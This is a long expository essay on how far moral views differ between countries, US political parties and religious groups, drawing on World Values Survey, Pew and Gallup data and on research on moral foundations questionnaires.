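Hanel, Maio and Manstead count two groups as more different than similar only if their answers overlap by less than half and their medians lie more than half the scale apart. Just 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries. These conditions are demanding. If two thirds of one country answer yes to a question and two thirds of another answer no, their answers still overlap by 67 percent, so the two countries would not count as more different than similar.

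Other researchers have also found that country matters more than the usual demographic labels. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how far apart the World Values Survey answers were for pairs of groups that differed in only one respect, such as country or gender. Its results imply that a pair differing in country was further apart than a pair differing in gender about 92 percent of the time, and further apart than a pair differing in education about 82 percent of the time. Small ICCs therefore don't mean that another standard label, such as class or age, explains more of the variation than country does. Most of the variation within countries is between people who also share these other labels.

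### Cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, measured how far apart two societies are with a single figure. Like Desmet and Wacziarg, they used the fixation index, treating each survey question as a place on the genome and each answer as a gene variant. They averaged the index, which runs from 0 to 1, over a wide range of questions about values, beliefs and behaviour. Their data came from 170,247 people in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014.

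Before calculating the distance, they merged graded answers such as "strongly agree" and "agree", because some populations choose extreme answers more readily than others. The distance therefore reflects which side people take, not how firmly they take it.

| | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| Germany | 0.080 | 0.114 |
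| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| Nigeria | 0.130 | 0.222 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Pakistan | 0.178 | 0.240 |
| Vietnam | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Canada is the closest country to the United States, and Egypt is the furthest from it. Vietnam is the closest to China, and Qatar is the furthest from it, at 0.262. Two countries at similar distances from a third can still be far apart. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States, and also from China, but the distance between them is 0.261, which is greater than the distance between the United States and any other country in the data.

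To give a sense of scale, Muthukrishna and colleagues work through a yes-no question that two thirds of one population and one third of another answer with yes. The distance is 0.11. (The formula they print for categorical answers would give 0.22, because it divides by the number of groups minus one. The published distances are therefore safer for ranking countries than for reading as exact shares of variation.)

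The distances are also somewhat related to behaviour. People in countries further from the United States donate less blood and return fewer lost wallets, with correlations of about −0.5, and their diplomats in New York left more parking tickets unpaid. Distance from China predicts these behaviours much less well. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that Americans may be psychological outliers, or that Western researchers have mostly studied traits that looked odd to them. Wealth may also explain part of the pattern, since many of the countries closest to the United States are rich.

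The average distance between regions was 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China, 0.09 in the European Union and 0.11 in India. On average, Indian regions differ from each other slightly more than India as a whole differs from the United States. Some regional samples had only about 100 people, which inflates the distances a little, but probably not enough to change this result.

### Do small shares mean that humanity agrees?

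Hanel, Maio and Manstead read their results as support for universalism, the view that culture has only a weak influence on values, attitudes and beliefs. Fischer and Schwartz wrote that their own results refuted strong claims that culture determines values. On this reading, the typical foreigner thinks much like the typical neighbour, and people who hear only about average differences will exaggerate them.

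In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so it shouldn't be studied through differences between individuals. They averaged World Values Survey responses by town and region and found that nations accounted for most of the variation between these averages, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

Averaging people's answers can raise the share of variation that lies between nations, even if nobody's views change. Suppose the variance between nations is 1 and the variance within them is 9, so that the between-nation share (the ICC) is 10 percent. If we compare towns instead of individuals, and represent each town by the average of 100 randomly chosen residents, personal differences mostly cancel out and the variance within nations falls from 9 to 0.09. Nations now account for 1 ÷ 1.09, or 92 percent, of the variation.

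This works only if towns in the same country resemble each other, and research has found that they do. Van Pinxteren describes a test in which Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede used a statistical procedure to group 299 regions of 28 countries by their residents' values. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew many of the borders, 58 of 64 regions were grouped with others from their own nation. Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, adds that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explain very little once one knows a person's nation. That may hold for values in general, but not for some particular acts, such as drinking, on which Nigeria's Muslims and Christians differ.

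Laws and institutions also aggregate opinions. A referendum turns millions of opinions into one rule, and the result doesn't show the losing side's views. If a majority share m of one country answers yes to a yes-no question and the same share of an equally large country answers no, the fraction of the variation that lies between the two countries is (2m − 1)².

| Majority in each country | Share of variation between them | Two people from different countries disagree | Two compatriots disagree |
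|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 67% | 11% | 56% | 44% |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 64% | 82% | 18% |

In every row the two countries would vote for opposite laws, even in the top row, where 99 percent of the variation lies within the countries.

Under the same formula, an ICC of 50 percent requires very large differences between countries. If half the world's countries condemned an act by 78 percent to 22 and the other half accepted it by the same margin, the ICC would be 31 percent, the same as the ICC for sexuality. It would reach 50 percent only if the opposing majorities were about 85 percent. The fact that no subject exceeds 50 percent is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds.

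Most moral variation can lie within countries even when countries reach opposite collective verdicts. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that comparing societies and comparing individual minds are separate enterprises with different goals, and that confusing them has held research back. Which comparison matters depends on what one wants to predict. In Pew's survey, 61 percent of Brazilians and 29 percent of Americans condemn gambling, so about 10 percent of the variation lies between the two countries. A Brazilian and an American picked at random disagree 55 percent of the time, compared with an average of 44 percent for two people from the same country. An AI system that followed each user's own view would often give different answers to two Brazilians, whereas one that followed the national majority would condemn gambling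 in Brazil but not in the United States.

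## Moral differences between political parties and camps

People choose their party partly for its moral views, but mostly don't choose their country. Two parties in one country might therefore disagree more than two countries do. Garcia-Rada and Norton tested this for Democrats and Republicans, using Pew's 2013 survey of 37,653 people in 39 countries. The survey covered premarital sex and the seven acts that Pew asked about again in 2025. The American sample was small, with 328 Democrats and 259 Republicans.

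Across the eight acts, the two parties' answers overlapped by 81 percent on average, from 66 percent on abortion to 93 percent on alcohol and contraception. Averaged over the same acts, 70 percent of all pairs of countries overlapped less than the two parties did.

That 70 percent is an average of results that varied widely by issue. On alcohol and contraception, 97 percent of country pairs were less alike than the parties, but on abortion only 42 percent were, with a confidence interval from 28 to 58 percent. So on abortion the parties were about as far apart as a typical pair of countries. The figure for affairs was 40 percent, but that is because people nearly everywhere condemn affairs, so most countries agree closely.

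### Do Americans agree because their views are middling?

Garcia-Rada and Norton considered the objection that Democrats and Republicans look alike only because Americans hold middling views by world standards. To meet it, they repeated the analysis on free speech, using a 2015 Pew survey of 40,786 people in 38 countries. Respondents said whether people should be able to make five kinds of statement in public, such as criticism of the government or calls for violent protest, or whether the government should be able to prevent them. The parties overlapped by 92 percent on average, and 79 percent of country pairs were less alike. (The paper says the parties were reliably closer than half of the country pairs on all five questions. But its interval for statements offensive to minorities runs from 40 to 77 percent, so this is true of only four.)

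I doubt any data on free speech could settle the matter, because a country's place in the world ranking doesn't determine how far apart its parties are. A middling national average could come from two parties at opposite extremes. An extreme average leaves less room for disagreement, since nearly everyone must give the same answer. If Americans are unusually permissive about speech, their parties can more easily show high overlap on speech than on abortion.

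A more serious problem is that the overlap measure treats "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" as different answers. Few Americans or Swedes object to contraception, for example, yet their answers in 2025 overlap by at most about 65 percent, because Swedes mostly call it acceptable and Americans mostly say it isn't a moral issue. Some of that difference may come from translation or local habits of speech. Democrats and Republicans mostly answer in the same language, so the measure probably overstates differences between countries relative to those between parties.

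### The parties in 2025

*What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) gives party figures on 15 acts from Pew's 2025 surveys in the United States. For 12 of these acts, the table below shows the percentage of each party that calls the act morally wrong. The overlaps for 2025 come from applying Garcia-Rada and Norton's formula to the full breakdown of answers.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Overlap 2025 | Overlap 2013 |
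|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 71 | 24 | 54 | 66 |
| Homosexuality | 59 | 20 | 61 | 75 |
| Death penalty | 20 | 48 | 72 | – |
| Pornography | 65 | 39 | 73 | – |
| Doctor-assisted death | 48 | 23 | 76 | – |
| Spanking children | 12 | 35 | 76 | – |
| Divorce | 33 | 13 | 78 | 77 |
| Being extremely rich | 7 | 29 | 78 | – |
| Gambling | 33 | 24 | 90 | 92 |
| Affairs | 93 | 88 | 95 | 85 |
| Alcohol | 17 | 15 | 98 | 93 |
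| Contraception | 9 | 7 | 98 | 93 |

On the seven acts in both surveys, the average overlap between the parties went from 83 percent in 2013 to 82 percent in 2025. But it fell by 12 points on abortion and 14 on homosexuality, in both cases to below the 2013 confidence interval, while it rose on affairs, alcohol and contraception. The rises might only reflect the changes in how Pew surveys Americans. The falls are harder to dismiss because the 2025 figures count independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Leaners are probably milder than committed partisans, so including them should have made the parties look more alike.

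The average would be even higher for a more representative set of acts, because Pew chose ones that people debate and left out those that nearly everyone condemns, such as murder and stealing.

Comparing only the shares of people who condemn an act avoids the trouble with the answer "not a moral issue." Of the 300 possible pairs among Pew's 25 countries, 72 percent are further apart on gambling than the two parties are. Only 33 percent are further apart on homosexuality, and 21 percent on abortion. Republicans condemn homosexuality as often as Indians do (59 percent), and Democrats about as often as the Japanese (21 percent). This comparison uses a different measure and fewer countries than the one for 2013, so the figures aren't a trend, but Garcia-Rada and Norton's reassuring average doesn't extend to the acts on which the parties differ most.

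A person's party helps predict whether they think abortion is wrong, but far from perfectly. A randomly chosen Republican and Democrat disagree on this 61 percent of the time, compared with an average of 39 percent for two members of the same party. If the parties are of equal size, differences between them account for about 22 percent of the variation in views.

### Which acts set the two majorities against each other

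The majorities of the two parties disagree about three of the 15 acts in Pew's survey: abortion, homosexuality and pornography. Two AI systems that each followed a different party's majority would disagree about those three and agree about the other 12. The death penalty and doctor-assisted death come close to dividing the majorities too. For each, 48 percent of one party condemns the act, and sampling error alone could have put that figure above or below 50 percent.

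Gallup, a polling company, finds more reversals. It asks about 1,000 Americans every May whether each of 20 behaviours is morally acceptable or morally wrong. According to Gallup's *Adultery, Cloning Still Seen as Most Immoral Behaviors* (2025), most Democrats but fewer than half of Republicans accepted seven of them: abortion, changing one's gender, gay or lesbian relations, sex between unmarried people, sex between teenagers, embryonic stem cell research and euthanasia. Most Republicans but not most Democrats accepted the death penalty and wearing fur. On the remaining 11 the parties were on the same side. Majorities of both accepted divorce, gambling, birth control and having a baby outside marriage, and neither party had a majority that accepted affairs, polygamy, pornography or human cloning, among others. (This is a slightly looser test than a majority reversal, because some people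 who don't call an act acceptable don't call it wrong either.)

One poll shows nine reversals in 20 acts and the other three in 15, partly because they ask about different acts and partly because they word their questions differently. On pornography, 41 percent of Democrats told Pew that it was not a moral issue, 20 percent that it was acceptable and 39 percent that it was wrong, so most Democrats don't condemn it, while most Republicans do. Gallup doesn't offer "not a moral issue" as an answer, and fewer than half of Democrats in its poll call pornography acceptable, which puts the parties on the same side. On the death penalty, Gallup's poll shows a reversal and Pew's doesn't.

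Large groups within a party can also differ from its majority. Evans and Corichi report that 58 percent of Democrats aged 65 and over condemn pornography, about the same share as among Republicans under 30 (60 percent). Nearly half of Democrats under 30 say being extremely rich is wrong, compared with 15 percent of the oldest Democrats, a 33-point gap that exceeds the 22-point gap between the parties. Among Black Protestants, who mostly vote Democratic, 55 percent condemn homosexuality.

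Some religious groups differ more on sexual morality than the parties do. White evangelical Protestants and people without a religion differ by 59 points on homosexuality and 55 on abortion, compared with 39 and 47 between the parties. On the death penalty, the parties differ more than these two religious groups do.

### Have the gaps grown?

In May 2026, 73 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans told Gallup that abortion was acceptable, according to Miami Herald's *American Acceptance of Birth Control, Babies Outside Marriage Plummets*. The figures were 60 and 5 percent for changing one's gender, 81 and 35 percent for gay or lesbian relations, and 33 and 76 percent for the death penalty. The next table compares these gaps, in percentage points, with those of earlier years from Gallup (2021) and Gallup's 2023 and 2025 polls. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Measures Moral Acceptability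 of Various Behaviors* gives several of the party percentages for 2025.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 38 | 57 | 58 | 55 |
| Changing one's gender | – | 55 | 62 | 55 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | – | about 40 | 48 | 46 |
| Death penalty | – | 42 | 31 | 43 |

Each party's figure is based on a few hundred people, so a change of several points from one year to the next means little. The swings on the death penalty are probably mostly noise. The gap between the parties on abortion grew too much between 2021 and 2023 to be mostly noise, and it has since levelled off.

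The party whose views shifted more depended on the issue. On abortion, Democrats shifted more than Republicans, after the Supreme Court's draft decision to end the constitutional right to abortion leaked in 2022. Gallup found that the share of Democrats who wanted abortion legal in all or most cases rose from 69 to 82 percent that year. Democrats' moral acceptance of abortion also rose sharply, while Republicans' support for legal abortion stayed near 20 percent. On gay and lesbian relations, Republicans shifted more. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that their acceptance fell from 56 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2025, while Democrats' acceptance reached a new high of 86 percent.

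Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* finds that, over a quarter of a century, party gaps have widened slightly on 12 of 20 behaviours, stayed about the same on six and narrowed on two (medical testing on animals and human cloning). Some of the 12 gaps widened only in 2025. Gallup's 2026 report, *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, found that majorities of both parties still accept birth control, divorce and gambling.

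### Political camps outside the United States

Garcia-Rada and Norton studied American parties mainly because data on them were the easiest to get. Figures on how supporters of other countries' parties judge particular acts are much harder to find. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey compared people who support the governing party with those who don't, but it compared how moral they think their compatriots are, not how they judge particular acts. In more than half of the 25 countries surveyed, people who didn't support the governing party were more likely than its supporters to call their fellow citizens immoral. In the United States, under a Republican president, 60 percent of Democrats and 46 percent of Republicans did so.

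Being out of power may therefore worsen people's view of their compatriots in many countries. But the camps in those countries may not disagree about abortion or homosexuality as much as American parties do. Where there are several large parties, voters can pick one that shares their economic views, and another can offer the same economic policies with different moral positions, so party might be a weaker clue to moral judgments than in a two-party system. This is a guess, and the American gaps shouldn't be assumed to hold in other countries until someone has checked it.

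### How far apart people think the parties are

Moral differences between liberals and conservatives are smaller than Americans believe. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked 2,212 visitors to a research website how much weight they put on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants answered some parts of the questionnaire as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would, so the researchers could compare guesses about each camp with its real answers.

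People correctly guessed that liberals put more weight on harm and fairness and conservatives put more on the other three, but they exaggerated the differences. On a six-point scale, liberals and conservatives actually differed by an average of 0.57 points, while participants imagined an average difference of 1.41 between the typical liberal and the typical conservative. That is larger than the actual difference between people who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale, which was 0.98.

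Liberals and conservatives both exaggerated how much the two camps differ, in their guesses about their own camp as well as the other, and liberals were the least accurate overall. The real gap between the camps in how relevant they considered harm to right and wrong was 0.57 points. Conservatives guessed 0.58, moderates 0.97 and liberals 1.78. But conservatives did worse than liberals on the relevance of purity, guessing a gap of 1.53 when the real one was 0.69. Graham and colleagues confirmed the exaggeration by comparing the guesses with the real answers of a nationally representative sample. However, all the guesses came from visitors to the website, and its conservative visitors may know more liberals than most conservatives do, so the finding about who is most accurate is less secure.

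Americans also overestimate how many of their political opponents approve of acts that hardly anyone defends. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024) asked about 700 Americans to estimate what percentage of each party approves of six acts: cheating on a spouse, embezzlement, tax fraud, cruelty to animals, viewing child pornography and wrongful imprisonment. The average estimate for the opposing party was 23 percent. Actual approval was below 5 percent in both parties, according to *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers.

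| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between liberals and conservatives in moral concerns (six-point scale) | 0.57 | 1.41 |
| Members of the opposing party who approve of blatant wrongs | under 5% | 23% |
| Members of one's own party who approve of blatant wrongs | under 5% | 13% |

The last row shows that people also overestimated approval in their own party, by at least 8 points. Surveys often find that people guess too high when a true percentage is very small. Roughly half of the error about opponents may therefore have nothing to do with politics. The remaining 10 points or so look like prejudice against the other side. Some respondents might have been insulting their opponents rather than reporting a belief, so Puryear and colleagues offered half of the participants 50 cents for estimates close to the truth. The payment made no significant difference, but it was a small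 incentive.

In an earlier study, 346 partisans judged whether the average opponent would call each of seven wrongs acceptable or immoral. Most expected opponents to call them immoral, but 27 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats said the average member of the other party would accept cheating on a spouse. Only about one in ten members of either party actually accepted it. Pew's survey, which had better national samples, puts the real figure lower, with 2 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats calling affairs acceptable and another 5 and 8 percent saying they aren't a moral issue.

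People can also be wrong about which moral differences separate liberals from conservatives. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes experiments in which participants responded to moral dilemmas as themselves and as they thought typical liberals and conservatives would. Each side presumed that its own members cared more about moral norms, such as rules against causing harm, but the two sides didn't reliably differ on this. Liberals were more sensitive to the consequences of an action, a difference participants didn't expect.

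### Policy, priorities and trust

People who agree about which acts are wrong can still be bitterly divided over laws, over which issues matter and over whether to trust each other. The polls give stronger evidence for some of these divisions than for others.

On the most contested acts, Democrats and Republicans disagree about legality roughly as much as they disagree about morality. In 2025, 81 percent of Democrats and about 20 percent of Republicans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases, a gap of about 61 points. The gap on whether abortion is morally acceptable was 58 points. For same-sex marriage, the gap on legality was 47 points, and the gap on whether gay and lesbian relations are morally acceptable was 48. In 2026, 37 percent of Republicans supported legal same-sex marriage and 35 percent called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable (Fortune, 2026).

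The critic has a better case on what the state should do about morality in general. Gallup found in 2026 that Democrats and Republicans are both gloomy about the country's moral values, and that majorities of both think government policies affect those values. But the share of Democrats who want the government to promote moral values has fallen from 58 percent in 1996 to 29 percent, and the gap with Republicans remains wide. A Democrat and a Republican who both call pornography wrong could easily disagree about whether to restrict it.

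These polls mostly don't measure priorities. Neither Pew nor Gallup asks which of the acts matters most to people, and neither list includes immigration, guns or taxes. Most members of both parties don't think it's wrong to be extremely rich, but we can't infer much from that about how much tax they think a billionaire should pay. Garcia-Rada and Norton cite research in which liberals and conservatives both wanted less inequality than they thought existed but differed over how much less, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement over budgets.

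Much of the distrust between the parties rests on mistakes about what the other side believes. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* cites strong evidence that both parties value democratic principles, but argues that members of each may believe their opponents don't. It also cites findings that partisans severely overestimate how much the other side dislikes them. In Puryear and colleagues' surveys, people who gave higher estimates of how many opponents approved of blatant wrongs were less willing to talk to those opponents.

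Correcting the mistake helps, at least briefly. In one experiment, participants expected to chat online with a member of the other party. Some first learned that this person condemned six blatant wrongs. They estimated that 9 percent of the opposing party approved of such wrongs, compared with an estimate of 15 percent among participants who learned nothing. Learning that the person condemned just one wrong didn't lower the estimate. Puryear and colleagues didn't test how long the effect lasts, and they note that corrections of other political misperceptions have worn off.

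## Questionnaires on moral foundations

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to condemn abortion, homosexuality and pornography, and Democrats are more likely to condemn spanking and the death penalty. Polls about individual acts show which judgments go together, but not why. Moral foundations theory, the best-known attempt to explain the pattern, traces moral judgments to a handful of basic concerns. Its questionnaires are designed to measure how much weight people give to each.

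### The theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version of the theory in 2004 to describe differences between cultures rather than parties. They went through lists of virtues from many societies and kept the concerns that appear widely and that evolutionary theorists had already tried to explain. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) matches each of the five foundations to a area of research: care to empathy and attachment, fairness to returning favours, loyalty to coalitions, authority to rank among primates, and purity to disgust and contamination.

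Moral foundations theorists describe the foundations as part of the "first draft" of the moral mind, which experience then edits. A foundation makes some of the rules that children hear easier to accept, but the rules themselves come from the surrounding culture. For example, anthropologists found that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because this broke purity practices connected with death. Few Westerners follow such a rule, but according to the theory they could have learned it, since they were born with the same foundation.

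Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and purity are the binding ones. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed that liberals build their morality on the individualizing foundations and conservatives on all five. Justice would make up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth for conservatives. Those fractions come from counting foundations, not from measuring anyone's views. Graham and colleagues did not expect the division to fit every society. They point out that communists have put the group above the individual, and that many libertarians on the right do the opposite.

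### What respondents rate

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items in two parts. In the first part, people rate how relevant each consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, again from 0 to 5. One purity statement is that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if no one is harmed.

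Each foundation has six items, and a person's score is the average of the six answers. Someone who answers 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 5 on the care items scores 4.5. Each foundation is scored separately, so a person can score high or low on all of them.

An early version of the questionnaire also asked whether someone's belief in astrology was morally relevant. Graham and colleagues excluded the 4 percent of respondents who rated it as relevant, assuming they weren't paying attention.

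### Four studies of liberals and conservatives

Graham and colleagues tested the political claim with four methods. In the first study, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated the relevance of 15 considerations. The further left people placed themselves, the more relevant they found care and fairness, and the further right, the more relevant they found loyalty, authority and purity. But these were differences of degree. People across the spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average didn't rate the other three as irrelevant, though the 2007 paper might lead one to expect that they would. The pattern was the same in the United States, Britain and a mixed group from other countries.

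The second study added moral statements, such as one about a soldier's duty to obey orders, and found larger political differences on the binding foundations. (Its 2,212 participants are the same people whose moral stereotypes Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) examined.)

In the third study, 8,193 people named the price at which they would secretly do something objectionable, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives demanded much more than liberals to violate the binding foundations. Liberals demanded slightly more to violate care, but this difference reversed when the researchers controlled for age, gender, education and religious attendance. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to break any moral rule for money. With the same controls, political identity predicted answers on purity only weakly, with a standardised coefficient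 of 0.11 compared with 0.42 for loyalty. Much of the political divide over purity may therefore reflect religious differences.

In the fourth study, the researchers counted words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are very liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches. Unitarian ministers used more words about care and fairness, while Baptist ministers used more about authority and purity. Contrary to the prediction, Unitarians also used more loyalty words. But raters then read the most influential words in context, without knowing which church they came from, and their ratings showed that Unitarians often used loyalty words to reject group loyalty. The sermons are useful evidence because they weren't written for a psychology study, although two denominations can't represent all liberals and conservatives.

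### How strong is the link with politics?

The people in the first three studies chose to visit a website, so they may be more political than the average person. To test how well the results hold up, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, collected 89 samples, including 33,804 people from independent samples and 192,870 from YourMorals.org, a site where visitors fill in moral questionnaires and see their scores. The basic pattern held, but it varied between countries and appeared inflated on YourMorals.org, partly because its visitors were more interested in politics.

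In two samples, the psychologists Davis and Rice and their colleagues found a weaker link between the binding foundations and conservatism among Black people than among White people. According to PsyPost, they wanted to test the theory on Black Americans because this group is on average both more religious and more liberal than White Americans. A Black churchgoer can care a great deal about purity and still identify as a liberal for other reasons, such as civil rights.

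More than half of those 89 samples were American. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 175 samples with 96,851 people from 89 other countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The table below gives his average correlations between each foundation and placing oneself on the right or calling oneself conservative. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in scores that goes with political identity. The last column translates the correlation into a comparison of two random people from the same sample. If scores and political views both follow bell curves, the chance that the more conservative person has the higher score is

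1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π,

where r is the correlation.

| | Correlation with conservatism | Share of variation | Chance that the more conservative person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 45% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 42% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 63% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |

At least 85 percent of the variation in every foundation is between people who share a political identity. Guessing from someone's politics whether they care more about suffering than their neighbour does is only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

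The correlations behind these averages also vary widely between samples. Based on the variance Castilla-Estévez reports, the correlation for authority should fall between about 0.08 and 0.63 in 95 percent of comparable samples. For care the range is −0.41 to 0.12, so in some places the right cares as much about harm as the left, or slightly more.

Some of the differences come from the choice of questionnaire. For every foundation except care, correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.2 stronger in samples that used the 30-item questionnaire than in those that used other measures of the same foundations. Because the correlations depend this much on wording, they can't entirely reflect the foundations themselves.

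### Why the link is stronger in individualist countries

Castilla-Estévez expected politics and morality to be more closely connected in individualist societies. He reasoned that in a traditional society, the left and the right both accept duties to the group, so they have less to disagree about. Where people are freer to form their own views, some drop those duties and others keep them, so the left and the right disagree more.

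His results fit this for some foundations. Fairness separated left from right more in countries that scored higher on individualism and self-expression, and authority separated them more in egalitarian countries. Purity separated them less where traditional values were strong. The effect is moderate. In a country 50 points higher on a 100-point individualism scale, the correlation between fairness and political orientation would be about 0.1 stronger. None of the 17 cultural measures he tested helped explain the results for care or loyalty.

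There are two duller explanations that could account for part of this. One is noise. If people answer a questionnaire inconsistently, the correlation that researchers observe is smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

Unreliable scales weaken the measured correlation between politics and moral foundations. If the true correlation is 0.40, a scale with a reliability of 0.80 would show about 0.36, and one with a reliability of 0.50 about 0.28. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, report that the original scales for care and fairness are particularly unreliable in most populations that aren't WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). The questionnaire could therefore produce weaker correlations there even if left and right were just as divided as in WEIRD populations.

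"Left" and "right" also mean different things in different places. Castilla-Estévez notes that in formerly communist countries, politics often sets nationalists and socialists against liberals and globalists. A left-wing nationalist who scores high on loyalty weakens the correlation, even if they agree with the right on little else.

### Two kinds of fairness

Critics objected that the original moral foundations theory neglected people's concern for equality, and later research found that beliefs about equality and about reward for merit are separate. Atari and colleagues therefore split fairness into equality and proportionality and wrote a new questionnaire. For example, if one person picks twice as many apples as another, equality means paying them the same, while proportionality means paying the first person double.

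They started with 116 statements and cut them to 36 by testing them on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then in 19 more countries. A final check in Canada brought the total to 25 populations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Each foundation again has six items.

| | Sample item from the revised questionnaire |
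|---|---|
| Care | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain." |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
| Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
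| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Scores on equality and proportionality were hardly related, so people who favoured equality did not generally reject proportionality. The average correlation across the 19 countries was 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. When the other foundations were held constant, people further to the left scored higher on equality and people further to the right scored higher on proportionality. Conservatives who scored lower on "fairness" in the earlier results may therefore have cared just as much about fairness as liberals did, but about a kind that the original items barely covered.

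The grouping of foundations into individualizing and binding also proved less general than the theory's founders first thought. Atari and colleagues treated the six foundations as points in a network. They joined two points when people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, after allowing for the remaining four, and then used an algorithm to look for clusters. American answers formed two clusters, one of care and equality and one of the other four foundations. Answers from Ireland and New Zealand showed a similar pattern. In Peru, equality clustered with purity. In the other 16 countries there was only one cluster, so people who scored high on care also tended to score high on authority and loyalty. Most people in the study apparently didn't see compassion and obedience as belonging to rival moral outlooks, as an American might.

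### How far populations differ

Atari and colleagues publish averages and standard deviations for the 19 countries, with about 205 people in each. These are enough to calculate an intraclass correlation (ICC) for each foundation. The table weights all countries equally.

| | Lowest average | Highest average | ICC | ICC without Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 | 14% | 7% |
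| Equality | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 | 10% | 7% |
| Proportionality | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 | 14% | 9% |
| Loyalty | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 | 18% | 12% |
| Authority | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 | 17% | 8% |
| Purity | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 | 30% | 29% |

Purity stands out for its ICC, which is close to the 31 percent that Palikot and colleagues found for questions about sexuality in the World Values Survey, probably because several purity items are about sex. If answers follow bell curves, Irish and Egyptian scores overlap by about 29 percent on purity but 79 percent on care.

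The rest of the table should be read with some caution. Japan has the lowest average on five foundations and Egypt the highest on five. It seems more likely that the Japanese avoid saying a statement describes them "extremely well" than that they care less than everyone else about suffering, merit, loyalty and authority all at once. Removing Japan roughly halves the ICC for care and for authority. More generally, people in countries culturally further from the United States tended to score higher on all six foundations, which could mean that they take morality more seriously or just that they agree more readily with statements. Comparing scores within each country avoids this problem. In Ireland, purity is the lowest of the six scores, 1.5 points below care, whereas in Egypt it is only 0.2 points below care.

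Purity scores differ even more by religion than by country. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. These three categories account for 46 percent of the variation in purity scores, compared with 7 to 9 percent of the variation in scores for care, equality and proportionality. But most of the Muslims lived in four Arab countries, so the 46 percent figure partly reflects nationality.

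### Do the scores mean the same thing everywhere?

Researchers check a questionnaire for measurement invariance in three steps. They test whether the same items group together in every country, whether each item is as closely related to its foundation in one country as in another, and whether people with the same underlying concern give the same answer wherever they live. If Egyptians agree that the body is like a temple because they know the phrase from sermons, while Argentines who care just as much about purity find it odd, the third condition fails, and the difference in average scores partly reflects familiarity with the phrase.

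The original questionnaire does badly on these tests. Atari and colleagues cite a study of its 20-item short form in 27 countries, which concluded that the form didn't support meaningful comparisons between countries. The intended five-factor model failed in the first nine countries tested. In each, it estimated a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the answers don't distinguish them. The students who took part saw the items in a fixed order, which may have made neighbouring answers too similar. Translation also causes problems. For example, researchers in Iran had difficulty with an item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural".

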